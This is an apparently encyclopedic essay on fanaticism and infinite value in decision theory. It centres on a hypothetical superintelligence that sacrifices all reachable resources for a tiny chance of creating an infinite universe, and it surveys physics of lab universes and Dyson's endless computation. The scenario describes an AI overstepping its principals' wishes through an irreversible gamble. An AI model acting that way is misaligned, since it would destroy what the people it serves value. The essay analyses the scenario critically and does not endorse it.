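# Superintelligent agents and speculative routes to infinite value

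## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

The problem of speculative infinite value, in ethics and decision theory, concerns agents that add up value across everything they can affect, rank their options by expected value and recognise no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Such an agent may give up a vast and nearly certain good for a tiny chance of an infinite one. Philosophers often discuss the problem using the example of a person with a little money choosing between charities. The problem is harder to dismiss for a superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any person, because it might be able to make this choice at the scale of galaxies.

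Suppose that a superintelligence controls all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, and must choose between two plans. The first is to turn those resources into habitats and computers and fill them with good lives until the usable energy runs out. This would almost certainly work. The second is to spend the same resources trying to create a new universe that would produce good lives forever. The agent knows that the physics behind this second plan is probably wrong, and it puts the chance of success at one in 10^100. If the attempt fails, the resources are gone and the good lives that the first plan would have produced never happen.

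Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) describes a similar choice. The safe option guarantees hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness for all sentient life on Earth. The gamble offers a one-in-10^100 chance of an even better future, and otherwise leads to instant annihilation. Tarsney expects most people to prefer the safe option however good the better future would be, but he argues that nobody can follow this intuition in every case without giving up other plausible principles. If the superintelligence simply maximises expected value, it chooses to try to create a new universe. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

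### Value, credence and infinity

Aggregative value is the view that the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives or experiences in it. If one good life is worth one unit, a world with a thousand such lives is worth a thousand units. Bostrom (2011) calls this view aggregationism in *Infinite Ethics*. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known example, but many other moral theories are partly aggregative, including those that combine a concern for total well-being with special duties to particular people. Aggregation matters for the superintelligence's choice because the trillionth good life adds as much value as the first.

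Views that do not simply add up value can face the same problem. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2022) points out that someone who cares about the average quality of lives faces a similar choice if a single blissful life could last forever, because that life would raise the average above any finite level.

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A person who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. In the opening case, the agent has a credence of one in 10^100 both that some unproven physics is true and that the agent could exploit it. Nobody has ever tried such a project, so this number is not based on how often they succeed.

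The essay *On infinite ethics* gives the usual reason for not setting that credence at zero, which is that a good Bayesian (someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them on evidence) keeps at least some credence in strange physics and strange theories of decision. Bostrom also thinks that any coherent, imaginable scenario should presumably get a positive probability. If the agent could rule out the new universe completely, it would have no reason to devote any resources to it.

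The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives, which is more than saving 4 for certain. Insurers and public health agencies routinely reason in something like this way.

The rule behaves differently when a value is infinite rather than just very large. Removing a billion lives from a world of 10^52 slightly lowers the total, but removing them from a world with infinitely many leaves it unchanged. A one-in-10^100 chance of 10^52 good lives has an expected value of only 10^-48 lives, so an agent can safely ignore it. The same chance of infinitely many good lives has infinite expected value, and still would if the chance were a billion times smaller.

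A long shot can have the higher expected value even if its prize is finite. At odds of one in 10^100, any prize above 10^152 good lives has a higher expected value than 10^52 good lives for certain. This is why Wilkinson states his principle of fanaticism in finite terms: for any certain good and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger good at that probability is better. An infinite prize is large enough at any probability above zero, but a finite one must be large enough to make up for its low probability, and an agent confined to known physics may have no such prize to pursue.

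### The finite good at stake

The reachable resources are the finite matter and energy that an expanding civilisation could ever use under known physics. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can occupy grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. Over the next 100,000 years, for instance, travellers from Earth could get no further than the Milky Way and its near surroundings. Over very long periods, the expansion of space caps the total volume they could reach. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that even if the universe is infinite, the part reachable from Earth is finite on the cosmological models it considers.

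They conclude that the value any decision can create is also finite, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Their argument assumes that there is a single universe, that it has an absolute speed limit and unavoidable thermodynamic losses, and that value depends on the physical world or on what physical brains can conceive. They admit that none of this justifies giving infinite possibilities a probability of zero, but they think the argument is strong enough to settle the matter for long-term planning by humans.

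Even if the superintelligence accepted everything Sandberg and Manheim say, there would still be a small probability that the physics is wrong, and an agent that maximises expected value has every reason to explore that possibility. Creating a universe, computing without end and reaching a larger world outside a simulation all require some part of their account to be wrong.

In a 2013 passage that Tarsney quotes, Nick Bostrom wrote that a future interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. This is the usual figure for what the agent would be giving up. The figure depends on people or their successors settling other stars, and on computers being able to run minds like human ones. To treat it as an amount of good, one must also assume that such lives would be worth living and that a digital life counts as much as a biological one. Wilkinson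 explicitly makes the last assumption for his own example.

An earlier calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows how numbers of this size arise. Bostrom counted about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that a civilisation could draw 10^42 operations per second of computing power from each star, and that 10^17 operations per second would be enough to match one human brain. Together, these figures give 10^38 minds running at once, or roughly 10^38 human lives per century. With ten billion biological humans per star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, so running minds on computers raises the total by a factor of 10^15.

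Bostrom's estimates have also changed over time. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the number of possible future human lives at 10^35 or more, and at 10^58 or more if digital persons count. The differences between these rough estimates greatly affect the estimated size of the sacrifice, but they hardly affect the choice between the two plans, because every estimate is finite and the project with the infinite prize has the higher expected value against all of them.

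Bostrom used the figure of 10^52 lives to show how much good the future could hold, and therefore how valuable it is to protect it. He reasoned that even if the estimate has only a one per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (The multiplication gives 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times his figure.) His calculation uses a tiny probability to justify protecting the resources within reach, but the same method would justify sacrificing them for a tiny chance of infinite value.

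### How the idea developed

The scenario descends from Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a person unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because a chance of eternal happiness is worth more than any finite pleasure they might lose by doing so. Bostrom notes that a sceptic can easily reply that people who reject the wager may not want Heaven infinitely much, which isn't irrational if reasons for action come from preferences.

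An agent with aggregative values cannot give this reply. If a world contains infinitely many good lives, each worth at least some fixed positive amount, and no infinite amount of bad to offset them, then its total value is infinite regardless of what anyone prefers. The agent cannot deny this without abandoning the aggregative view. This makes the ethical version of the problem harder to escape than Pascal's original.

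Bostrom circulated the first version of *Infinite Ethics* in 2003. *Astronomical Waste* appeared the same year, with a footnote that set aside the possibility of infinitely many people. His main concern in *Infinite Ethics* was infinitarian paralysis: if the world already holds infinite value, no finite act changes the total. One of the repairs he examined, the extended decision rule, ranks acts first by the chance of infinite good minus the chance of infinite bad. He objected that this rule would justify enormous sacrifices for almost no chance of success.

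The same paper contains an early form of the superintelligence's second plan. Bostrom imagines that our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite cosmos. He offers the story as reassurance that, if this is the most likely way to infinite value, people alive today can best promote it through ordinary decency. Ending world hunger probably makes capable, well-meaning descendants more likely, while genocide probably makes them less likely.

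That reassurance holds only for someone living centuries before the technology exists, who can do little for it except help keep civilisation in good order. The superintelligence is in the position of the descendants, because it already has the resources and can use them directly for the attempt.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, took up the theme in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of advanced AI. *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, the first post, from 2014, is about trade and doesn't involve a search by a superintelligence. The argument is that a total utilitarian should have been willing to trade influence in our universe for influence in universes with far greater resources, and so might reasonably act as if the trade had already happened.

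The second post, Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), introduces a superintelligence descended from us. This agent uses some fraction of our universe's resources to search for much larger universes that its decisions could influence, perhaps because they contain simulations of ours. Wei Dai doesn't go nearly as far as the opening case. His agent first determines that the search is advisable, and he recommends that people now preserve and improve their philosophical competence so that someone can eventually work out the right thing to do.

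*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, another online exchange, weighed creating universes in a laboratory against working on friendly AI (AI that would act in humanity's interest). It also raised the possibility that an average new universe would contain more bad than good, in which case creating infinitely many of them would be a catastrophe.

Wilkinson presents a compact version, which he calls Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would distribute malaria bednets, which would certainly prevent one death. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might let minds live blissfully forever, and there is a tiny chance that this donation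 would determine whether they do.

Expected value favours the research even if the chance is one in 10^100, and even if the $2,000 would otherwise have saved a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this verdict goes against his own intuition, but he defends it. His donor and the superintelligence face choices of the same form. The one practical difference is that the donor risks $2,000 and the life it would have saved, while the superintelligence risks nearly everything of value that could ever have existed within its reach.

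The case also differs from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises someone an astronomical reward for handing over their wallet. Here, the agent finds the unlikely payoff itself, without anyone offering it.

People may reach any of three verdicts about such an agent. The first is that it is misaligned, meaning it fails to pursue what the people it serves want, since hardly anyone would choose to stake the whole future on an attempt that will almost certainly fail. The second is that the agent is right, and that correct values require the attempt, however strange it looks. The third is that the agent's conclusion discredits its decision rule, and that no agent, human or artificial, should rank its options by expected value when the stakes are infinite.

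## How a tiny chance of infinite value outranks everything finite

The case for spending everything on a new universe made the simplifying assumption that the attempt has infinite expected value, while filling the reachable resources with good lives has only finite expected value. But the ordinary plan's expected value is finite only if the plan has no chance of leading to infinite good. An agent with some credence in strange physics cannot rule out that chance, because the civilisations it builds might find a way to live forever. Both plans then have infinite expected value and are equal under ordinary arithmetic with infinity, so the agent needs a further principle to prefer the gamble.

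### The tie under ordinary infinity

Standard expected-value calculations use a single positive infinite value, ∞. Any positive chance of it, however small, is also worth ∞, and adding or subtracting a finite number doesn't change this.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) used these rules to argue that Pascal's reasoning is invalid even if its premises are true. He grants Pascal a positive probability that God exists, an infinite reward for wagering for God if God exists, and finite payoffs in every other case. The expected value of wagering for God is then infinite and that of wagering against God is finite, which is why Pascal thought the choice was obvious.

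But suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ plus half of a finite number is still ∞, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering for God outright. The same is true if the condition is much less likely, such as a particular lottery ticket winning or a meteor passing through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. Nobody has to randomise on purpose, because a person who ignores the question, or even worships the devil, might still end up wagering for God one day. Any chance of this is enough, so every act open to a rational person has the same infinite expected value.

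*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, a later reply, credits the mixed-strategies idea to Duff in 1986 and denies that it offers a way out of the wager. Hájek concludes that decision theory cannot use such simple infinite utilities, since practical reasoning is surely not useless. An infinite payoff makes the exact probability irrelevant, which is why Pascal's argument works at any probability and also why it breaks down.

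The tie covers far more than the two plans. The superintelligence could try to create a universe, build habitats or switch itself off, and each would leave some chance of infinite good. If it uses ordinary infinity, it has no reason to prefer one over another. Multiplying by infinity therefore leads the agent to sacrifice everything for a long shot only if it can also tell one infinite expectation from another.

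### Preferring the more probable infinity

George Schlesinger, writing about Pascal's wager, proposed a natural fix for cases where every option has infinite expected value, which is to choose the option most likely to secure the reward. Wagering for God outright then beats tossing the coin, and tossing the coin beats rolling the die. Hájek finds the principle plausible at first sight, but notes that it is an addition to decision theory and that Pascal never appealed to it.

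Bostrom's extended decision rule generalises Schlesinger's principle. It counts infinite bad as well as infinite good, and it uses finite value to settle any remaining ties. For each act A, the agent needs two probabilities. P(∞+ | A) is its credence, given that it performs A, that the good in the world is infinite while the bad is finite or absent. P(∞− | A) is its credence, given the same act, that the bad is infinite while the good is finite or absent. The agent then proceeds in two steps:

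1. For each act, subtract P(∞− | A) from P(∞+ | A), and keep only the acts for which the difference is largest. If one act remains, the agent ought to perform it.
2. If several acts remain, work out the expected value of the world under each, on the assumption that the world contains only finite value. Any act that gives the highest figure is right, and the others are wrong.

Subtracting the chance of infinite bad from the chance of infinite good can reverse the ranking given by Schlesinger's principle. Suppose one act has a 3 per cent chance of infinite good and a 2.5 per cent chance of infinite bad, while another has a 1 per cent chance of infinite good and no chance of infinite bad. Schlesinger's principle ranks the first act higher because it makes infinite good more likely. The extended decision rule ranks the second higher because its difference is 1 percentage point, compared with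 0.5 for the first.

Worlds that contain both infinite good and infinite bad count towards neither probability. Bostrom designed the rule partly for such worlds, as a remedy for infinitarian paralysis. If the agent's acts make no difference to the infinite values, the agent can still choose between them by considering the chance that the world is finite. But finite value matters only when acts tie exactly at the first step, so no amount of it can make up for even a slightly lower chance of infinite good.

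### One choice worked out three ways

Suppose the superintelligence has two options. Option A guarantees 10^52 good lives and has a 10^-20 chance of infinite good. Option B gives no finite good but has a 1.1 × 10^-20 chance of infinite good. Neither has any chance of infinite bad. B's only advantage is an extra 10^-21 chance of infinite good, or one in a billion trillion.

Under ordinary infinity the options tie. Option A is worth 10^52 + 10^-20 × ∞ = ∞, and option B is worth 1.1 × 10^-20 × ∞ = ∞. They would still tie if the 10^52 lives were removed from A or if B's chance were a trillion times smaller.

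The extended decision rule selects B at the first step because 1.1 × 10^-20 is greater than 10^-20. The agent would reach the second step, where the 10^52 lives would determine the choice, only if the two chances were exactly equal.

The third method replaces ∞ with hyperreal numbers. These include the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers of many different sizes, and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The usual rules of arithmetic still apply, so adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal makes it larger and halving it makes it smaller.

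Each hyperreal can be thought of as an endless list of ordinary numbers. The list 5, 5, 5 and so on is the number 5. The list 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually passes every finite number and stands for an infinite number called ω (omega). The list 2, 4, 6 and so on is 2ω, and the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is the infinitesimal 1/ω. If the entries of one list are larger than those of another from some point onwards, the first list stands for the larger number.

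Suppose the infinite prize is worth ω. B's extra chance is then worth 10^-21 × ω, which is the list 10^-21, 2 × 10^-21, 3 × 10^-21 and so on. The entries reach 10^52 at the 10^73rd place and exceed it from then on, and they eventually exceed any other finite number too. The extra chance is therefore worth more than the 10^52 lives, and B is better by an infinite amount.

| Method | Option A | Option B | Preferred option |
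|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infinity | ∞ | ∞ | Neither |
| Extended decision rule (first step) | 10^-20 | 1.1 × 10^-20 | B |
| Hyperreal numbers | 10^52 + 10^-20 × ω | 1.1 × 10^-20 × ω | B |

An agent using either of the last two methods gives up 10^52 good lives and will almost certainly get nothing in return.

### Ord's hyperreal method

The example assumed that the prize was worth ω. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) explains how to arrive at such a number. For an endless future, he lists the running total of value at each moment and treats the list as a hyperreal. A future with one unit of value every year has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it is worth ω. A future with two units every year is worth 2ω. If the first future had no value in its first year, it would be worth ω − 1. With ordinary infinity, all three futures would have the same value.

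Ranking endless futures does not require hyperreals. As Ord acknowledges, it is enough to check whether one future's running total eventually overtakes the other's and stays ahead. But the superintelligence is unsure which future each act would produce, so it needs numerical values that it can multiply by probabilities, not just a ranking.

Hyperreals also remove Hájek's tie. A one-in-a-million chance of ω is worth a millionth of ω, which is less than ω. Ord adds that the tie violates a basic principle of decision theory, that one option is better than another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Hájek had already made a similar repair using the surreal numbers, another system with infinite numbers of many sizes. In either system, a higher chance of the same prize has a higher expected value, so Schlesinger's advice follows from expected value and the agent doesn't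 need it as an extra rule.

The hyperreal method and the extended decision rule can still disagree, because the rule depends only on the probability of infinite good, not on its size. Suppose the infinite prize were worth 2ω under option A but still ω under B. The extended decision rule would still select B for its higher probability. The hyperreal method would favor A, since a 10^-20 chance of 2ω is worth more than a 1.1 × 10^-20 chance of ω, even before counting the 10^52 lives. Bostrom noticed this problem and left it unclear how his rule should handle infinities of different sizes.

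Some infinite prizes, which Ord calls lesser infinities, are so much smaller than ω that a tiny chance of ω outranks them as well. One of his examples is Freeman Dyson's 1979 proposal that a civilisation with finite energy could live forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Its periods of activity become so sparse that Ord values such a future at roughly the logarithm of ω. Any ordinary positive chance of a future worth ω has a higher expected value than a guaranteed future of this kind. An agent using hyperreals could therefore give up a guaranteed infinite future for a tiny chance of a better one.

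Rankings like these violate continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. For any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, continuity requires that some probability of getting the best rather than the worst be exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Suppose the worst outcome is nothing, the middle one is 10^52 good lives and the best is ω. If the probability of ω is zero, the gamble is worse than the 10^52 lives, but at any ordinary probability above zero it is better, so no ordinary probability makes the two equal.

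Ord thinks one can either drop the continuity axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities, and he finds both options reasonable because some alternatives seem to be worth infinitely more than others. With infinitesimals, the balancing probability is 10^52 divided by ω. But anyone who thinks rationality requires continuity with ordinary probabilities must deny that any outcome is infinitely better than another, and an agent with aggregative values can't do that.

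The agent might also avoid this result by assigning the infinite prize an infinitesimal probability. Hájek points out that a credence of 1/ω in a prize of ω has an expected value of 1. The agent would then give up at most one good life for the chance. But the infinitesimal must be small enough for the prize, since a credence of 1/√ω would still give an infinite expected value. An infinitesimal credence also requires the agent to be more confident of failure than any finite odds can express, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could justify such confidence.

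Ord's method has limits. Running totals need a starting point, which is easy enough to choose in time but harder in space, because our universe has no natural centre. Some totals also swing back and forth without settling, and their hyperreal value can depend on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the hyperreal numbers. Ord says the method needs much more development before it could work in a physically realistic universe. These limits don't affect the comparison between A and B, which assumes that both options offer the same prize.

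### The same pattern with finite prizes

Someone who thinks infinite value is impossible still has to deal with fanaticism, because Wilkinson defines it using only finite values. The definition compares a guaranteed value v with a gamble that yields V with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Under fanaticism, however tiny ε is, some finite V makes the gamble better.

If value has no upper limit, an agent that maximises expected value must prefer a tiny probability ε of a large enough value V to any guaranteed finite value v. The gamble's expected value is ε × V, which is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If value is linear, meaning that each additional good life adds the same amount, we can measure v in lives, and a world with more than v/ε good lives is enough. For a gamble with a probability of 10^-20 to beat a guaranteed 10^52 lives, the prize must be more than 10^72 lives.

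The lack of an upper limit on value matters more here than the linearity. Suppose the agent ranked its options by the expected square root of the number of lives, so that each additional life counted for less. The prize would then have to exceed 10^92 lives instead of 10^72, but some prize would still be large enough. The agent escapes fanaticism only if additional lives eventually count for so little that the total value approaches a ceiling.

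The zero in the definition doesn't have to mean an empty world because, as Wilkinson notes, only the differences between the outcomes matter. Losing the gamble could leave a world full of blissful lives or one full of suffering, and fanaticism would still require the agent to take it for a large enough prize.

If a finite prize V replaces the infinite one, option B has a higher expected value than option A only if V is greater than 10^73 good lives, because B's extra 10^-21 chance of the prize must make up for the 10^52 lives it gives up. If the prize is 10^60 lives, the extra chance adds only 10^39 expected lives, so the agent chooses A. If the prize is 10^80 lives, the extra chance adds 10^59 expected lives, so the agent chooses B.

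Hájek similarly shows that Pascal's argument could work with a finite heaven. A large enough finite reward would make it rational to wager for God even for the most sceptical of all the people, past and future, who give God's existence some ordinary probability above zero. Unlike an infinite reward, a finite one also makes wagering outright better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager.

A finite prize justifies the sacrifice only if it is likely enough. A prize of 10^80 lives is worth less than 10^52 certain lives once its probability falls below 10^-28. An agent that found a mistake in its physics and lowered its credence below that point could return to building habitats. An infinite prize, however, justifies the sacrifice at any ordinary nonzero probability. If the agent learned that the project was a trillion times less likely to work than it had thought, it would remain just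 as committed, unless another route to infinite value now looked more promising.

A finite prize can also fail to dominate a decision if its probability falls quickly enough as its size grows. Bostrom asks whether this always happens with a stranger like the one in Pascal's mugging, so that the chance of the stranger keeping a promise falls at least in proportion to the promise's size. If a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less likely to be kept, its expected value is no higher. An infinite prize, however, has infinite expected value at any probability above zero, no matter how small.

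### Bostrom's two complaints

Bostrom first objects to the sacrifices the extended decision rule would demand. He imagines an act that raises the probability of infinite good by less than a trillionth of a percentage point, with no offsetting effect on the probability of infinite bad. As a side effect, the act would certainly cause a galactic calamity that devastates a million human species. The rule would require an agent to perform this act, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

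He allows that someone might tolerate this result if such choices arose only in far-fetched cases, where many moral theories give strange advice. But an agent that controls the reachable resources and gives some credence to a technology for creating universes ordinarily faces such a choice.

The second complaint is that all of ethics would depend on remote speculation. Any coherent story in which a deity uses infinite power for good or ill, depending on what people do, would outweigh every finite consideration unless an opposing possibility cancelled it exactly. Even the wrongness of genocide would depend on how genocide affects the probability of infinite good or bad, or on the slim chance that the universe is finite. Bostrom finds it hard to believe that this wrongness could "dangle on such a dainty thread".

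He does offer a partial defence. The immediate reasons against genocide would stay familiar, including the harm to its victims, the wars it leads to and the cooperation it destroys. Only the ultimate explanation of why these things matter would be obscure, and most people have never heard of other moral theories' ultimate explanations either. This defence helps with acts that ordinary morality already condemns, but much less with a proposal to use a galaxy's resources for a physics experiment, where the obscure explanation is the only reason to act.

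Ord accepts that his own theory is fanatical. He doubts that a different treatment of infinity would solve the problem, because similar problems arise with large finite values. His best guess is that morality can demand only so much, so an agent may sometimes choose an option that is not the best. But this would only permit an agent to choose a lesser option, without giving it a reason to, so an agent built to take the best available option would still take it.

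Bostrom had also argued that limiting how much effort morality requires does not address fanaticism, because the problem is where the effort goes. A superintelligence that had to devote only a tenth of its resources to doing good would still use that tenth on the experiment.

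## Creating universes and computing without end

So far the experiment has been little more than a small chance of infinite value. Physicists have studied two versions of it in some detail: making a new universe in a laboratory, and keeping a civilisation thinking forever on a finite store of energy. An agent considering either would need to know what physics the attempt depends on, what it would use up, what it would produce, and whether anyone could tell if it had worked.

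### How a few kilograms could become a universe

Proposals to create a universe rely on inflation, the theory that our universe began when a tiny region of space expanded exponentially. The region was in a false vacuum, a temporarily stable state with more energy than the lowest possible state, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. Unlike a gas, a false vacuum keeps the same energy density as it expands, so the region contains more energy as it grows. Negative gravitational energy offsets the increase.

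Linde (1991) points out in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* that, without inflation, making a universe as large and long-lived as ours would take at least as many particles as the observable universe contains. Inflation reduces the requirement to a seed larger than a certain critical size. A denser seed can be smaller, and the energy it needs is inversely proportional to the square root of its energy density, so a seed a hundred times denser needs a tenth of the energy.

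Linde's estimates of the mass needed to create a universe range from about a hundred kilograms for new inflation to a few hundred-thousandths of a gram for chaotic inflation, which can start at far higher densities. A later review, *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018), gives a mass of about 10 kilograms and a radius of about 10^-24 centimetres for inflation at a typical energy of 10^14 GeV, roughly ten billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider.

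In the original models of a laboratory-made universe, which *How to create a universe* describes, a thin wall separates a ball of false vacuum from the ordinary space around it. The outside pushes inward on this wall, so the bubble can grow only by making its own space, not by expanding into the laboratory. In Edge's *A Universe in Your Backyard*, the physicist Alan Guth explains that a large enough patch forms a wormhole and slips through it. From our side it always looks small, more or less like an ordinary black hole, while on the inside it can grow without limit. According to Time, the wormhole would then pinch off almost at once, leaving the new universe inaccessible from ours.

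### Farhi and Guth's obstacle

Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, showed that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows past the critical size must have emerged from an initial singularity. A singularity is a point where density becomes infinite and known physics stops applying, as at the Big Bang, and nobody knows how to make one. *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008) notes that a bubble without an initial singularity is too small to inflate.

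The proof assumes, roughly, that a light ray never meets negative energy. Almost all theories of matter satisfy this condition if quantum effects are ignored. The proof covers only spherical bubbles. For other shapes, Farhi and Guth stated a condition that a bubble would have to satisfy to avoid a singularity, but they did not know whether any bubble could.

Quantum tunnelling, in which a system crosses an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics, may offer a way round the obstacle. In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?*, Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990) considered a bubble small enough to make without a singularity. Classically, it would grow to a maximum radius and then collapse. They investigated whether it could instead tunnel into a larger bubble of the same mass, which would become a new universe. They tried two methods of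 calculating the probability and found flaws in one.

Linde reports that these calculations and others by Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski indicated that the process was possible, but he raises two problems. Both groups assumed a very thin bubble wall, and he knew of no standard version of new or chaotic inflation in which that would be accurate. They also assumed that someone could make the small bubble. The only known way is to heat a region until it changes into the false vacuum, and in realistic models the hot gas then has much more energy than the false vacuum. Such a bubble behaves quite differently from the empty bubbles in the calculations. Many bubble solutions are also unstable, so a slight departure from a perfect sphere grows.

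Later work has proposed ways around the obstacle, but it remains unsettled whether any of them works. Ansoldi and Guendelman, in *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, count at least two approaches that evade the singularity theorems, but they list the tunnelling process among the open issues. In the breathing-bubble model, a stable, pulsating bubble loses mass, perhaps by giving off radiation, and then starts to inflate. Depending on the energy in its surface, it either becomes a separate universe or "eats up" the one around it. If the second outcome is possible, a failed attempt could destroy the rest of the agent's reachable resources as well as the materials it put in.

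### The odds of success and the cost of trying

Linde made his own estimate by a simpler method. He asked how often random fluctuations would happen to combine into a region large enough and energetic enough to inflate. In empty space this could occur anywhere, so nobody could control it. Heating a small region makes it more likely and fixes where it happens. For one simple model of chaotic inflation, the highest probability he could get this way is about

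exp(−Cπ² / λ^(3/4)).

Here λ measures how strongly the field that drives inflation interacts with itself, and C is a number of order one that the method does not determine. Setting C to 1 gives these values:

| Interaction strength λ | Highest probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 10^-24 |
| 0.015 | 10^-100 |
| 0.01 | 10^-136 |

The one-in-10^100 chance in the opening case therefore corresponds to a λ of about 0.015. But all these figures are very imprecise, since doubling C squares the probability, turning 10^-24 into 10^-48.

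Linde concludes that a creator would need "a very good laboratory indeed". At λ = 0.015, getting the best odds requires heating to about a third of the Planck temperature, which is around 10^32 degrees. New inflation works at lower energies, but the odds are far worse because it needs a larger region. If its energy scale were a tenth of the Planck scale, the exponent would be a thousand times larger, and the 10^-24 in the table would become about 10^-24,000.

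He also doubts parts of his own method. A new region might collapse before it can expand, or it might start inflating too early and push away the fluctuations it still needs. In the second case, a small bubble would first have to form and then tunnel, and his figures would only be upper bounds.

The seed itself would require almost no resources from a superintelligence, but the machinery and repeated attempts would require far more. Linde's formula gives rough odds for a single heated region, so an agent that heats more regions for longer gets more chances. An agent that puts the probability of infinite good above everything else could keep building laboratories as long as each one increased that probability at all.

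However, repetition helps only if the theory is right. If no bubble can tunnel into a new universe, every attempt will fail. The agent's total chance of success therefore can't exceed its credence that the process is physically possible, no matter how many times it tries.

### What the creator would get

Creating one new universe like ours would not guarantee infinite value, because it might run down just as ours seems likely to. Inflation that keeps reproducing itself has greater potential value. If chaotic inflation starts at a high enough energy density, fluctuations keep starting new inflating regions and the process never ends. Reducing Suffering's *Lab universes creating infinite suffering* quotes Linde's remark that a milligram of inflating matter may be enough to create "not one universe but infinitely many".

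The creator would have almost no influence over what lived there. Linde points out that nobody could extract energy from the new universe or move into it, since it starts out microscopic and extremely dense and then separates from ours. Nobody could leave a message in it either, because inflation would stretch any writing so much that the inhabitants would spend billions of billions of years inside the corner of a single letter.

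He found one exception, which is that a creator might be able to select the new universe's low-energy laws of physics, including the masses of its particles, by choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields. This would require an underlying theory that allows a great many sets of laws, as string theory does. A superintelligence could then try to choose laws under which life is possible. It is much harder to see how it could favour happy lives over miserable ones, since both could exist under the same physics.

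Even this limited control seems to conflict with the pursuit of infinite value. Linde's exception applies when inflation starts at a fairly low energy density, so the chosen laws survive. When inflation starts at a high density and reproduces forever, different regions end up with every set of laws the theory allows, and the creator's chosen laws no longer hold throughout.

The agent would then be making universes of every kind, and the result could be infinitely bad as easily as infinitely good. If the universes contained infinitely many good lives and infinitely many terrible ones, the extended decision rule would count that outcome towards neither of its two probabilities. Creating universes looks attractive only if the agent has some reason to expect mostly good lives, and the physics does not provide one.

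The agent probably also couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. *Stability, Singularities and Mass Thresholds in Child Universe Production* (Ansoldi 2007) describes an original universe that "witnesses at most the formation of a black hole". Linde expects this black hole to evaporate in a microscopic time. A failed attempt might look the same, because 10 kilograms in a region 10^-24 centimetres across is already about as compact as a black hole of that mass. Ansoldi and Guendelman treat detecting such universes as an open problem. Unless someone solves it, an agent that had already created infinitely many universes would have no clear signal to stop creating them and start building habitats.

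### Thinking forever on finite energy

Computation could continue forever without a new universe if minds in this one had a way to go on thinking. In his 1979 scheme for this, Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, so people could move into whatever hardware suits a cold universe. He also assumed that a colder copy of a mind would have the same experiences more slowly, with each thought taking twice as long at half the temperature.

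A mind uses less energy per thought at lower temperatures. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000), which sets out the scheme before criticising it, explains that the power a mind needs falls with the square of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the power to a quarter but doubles the time each thought takes, so each thought uses half as much energy. If the temperature keeps falling, an endless series of thoughts can use a finite total amount of energy, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

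Waste heat complicates this. The maximum rate at which a given amount of matter can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, so below a certain temperature a mind would produce more heat than it could radiate. Dyson's solution was for the civilisation to hibernate between bursts of thinking and keep radiating heat while it sleeps.

Suppose the civilisation's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(-p), where t is the age of the universe. The pace of experience depends on both, so total experienced time is the sum of t^(-2p) over all future time, which is infinite if p is 1/2 or less. The energy used is the sum of t^(-3p), which is finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p greater than 1/3 and no more than 1/2 therefore gives infinite experience for finite energy.

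Dyson used p = 3/8 as an example. When the universe reached 10,000 times its present age, the civilisation would be at about 1/32 of its starting temperature and awake about 1/32 of the time. Total experienced time would rise tenfold with each 10,000-fold increase in the universe's age, without limit. If p were exactly 1/2, experienced time would grow only with the logarithm of t, which matches the value Ord gives such a future.

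Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours. An agent that trusted his physics could set aside that much energy and use nearly everything else to support ordinary good lives. But if it valued infinite futures with hyperreal numbers, it would count a society twice as large as twice as valuable, and so would have a reason to save all its energy for the cold future.

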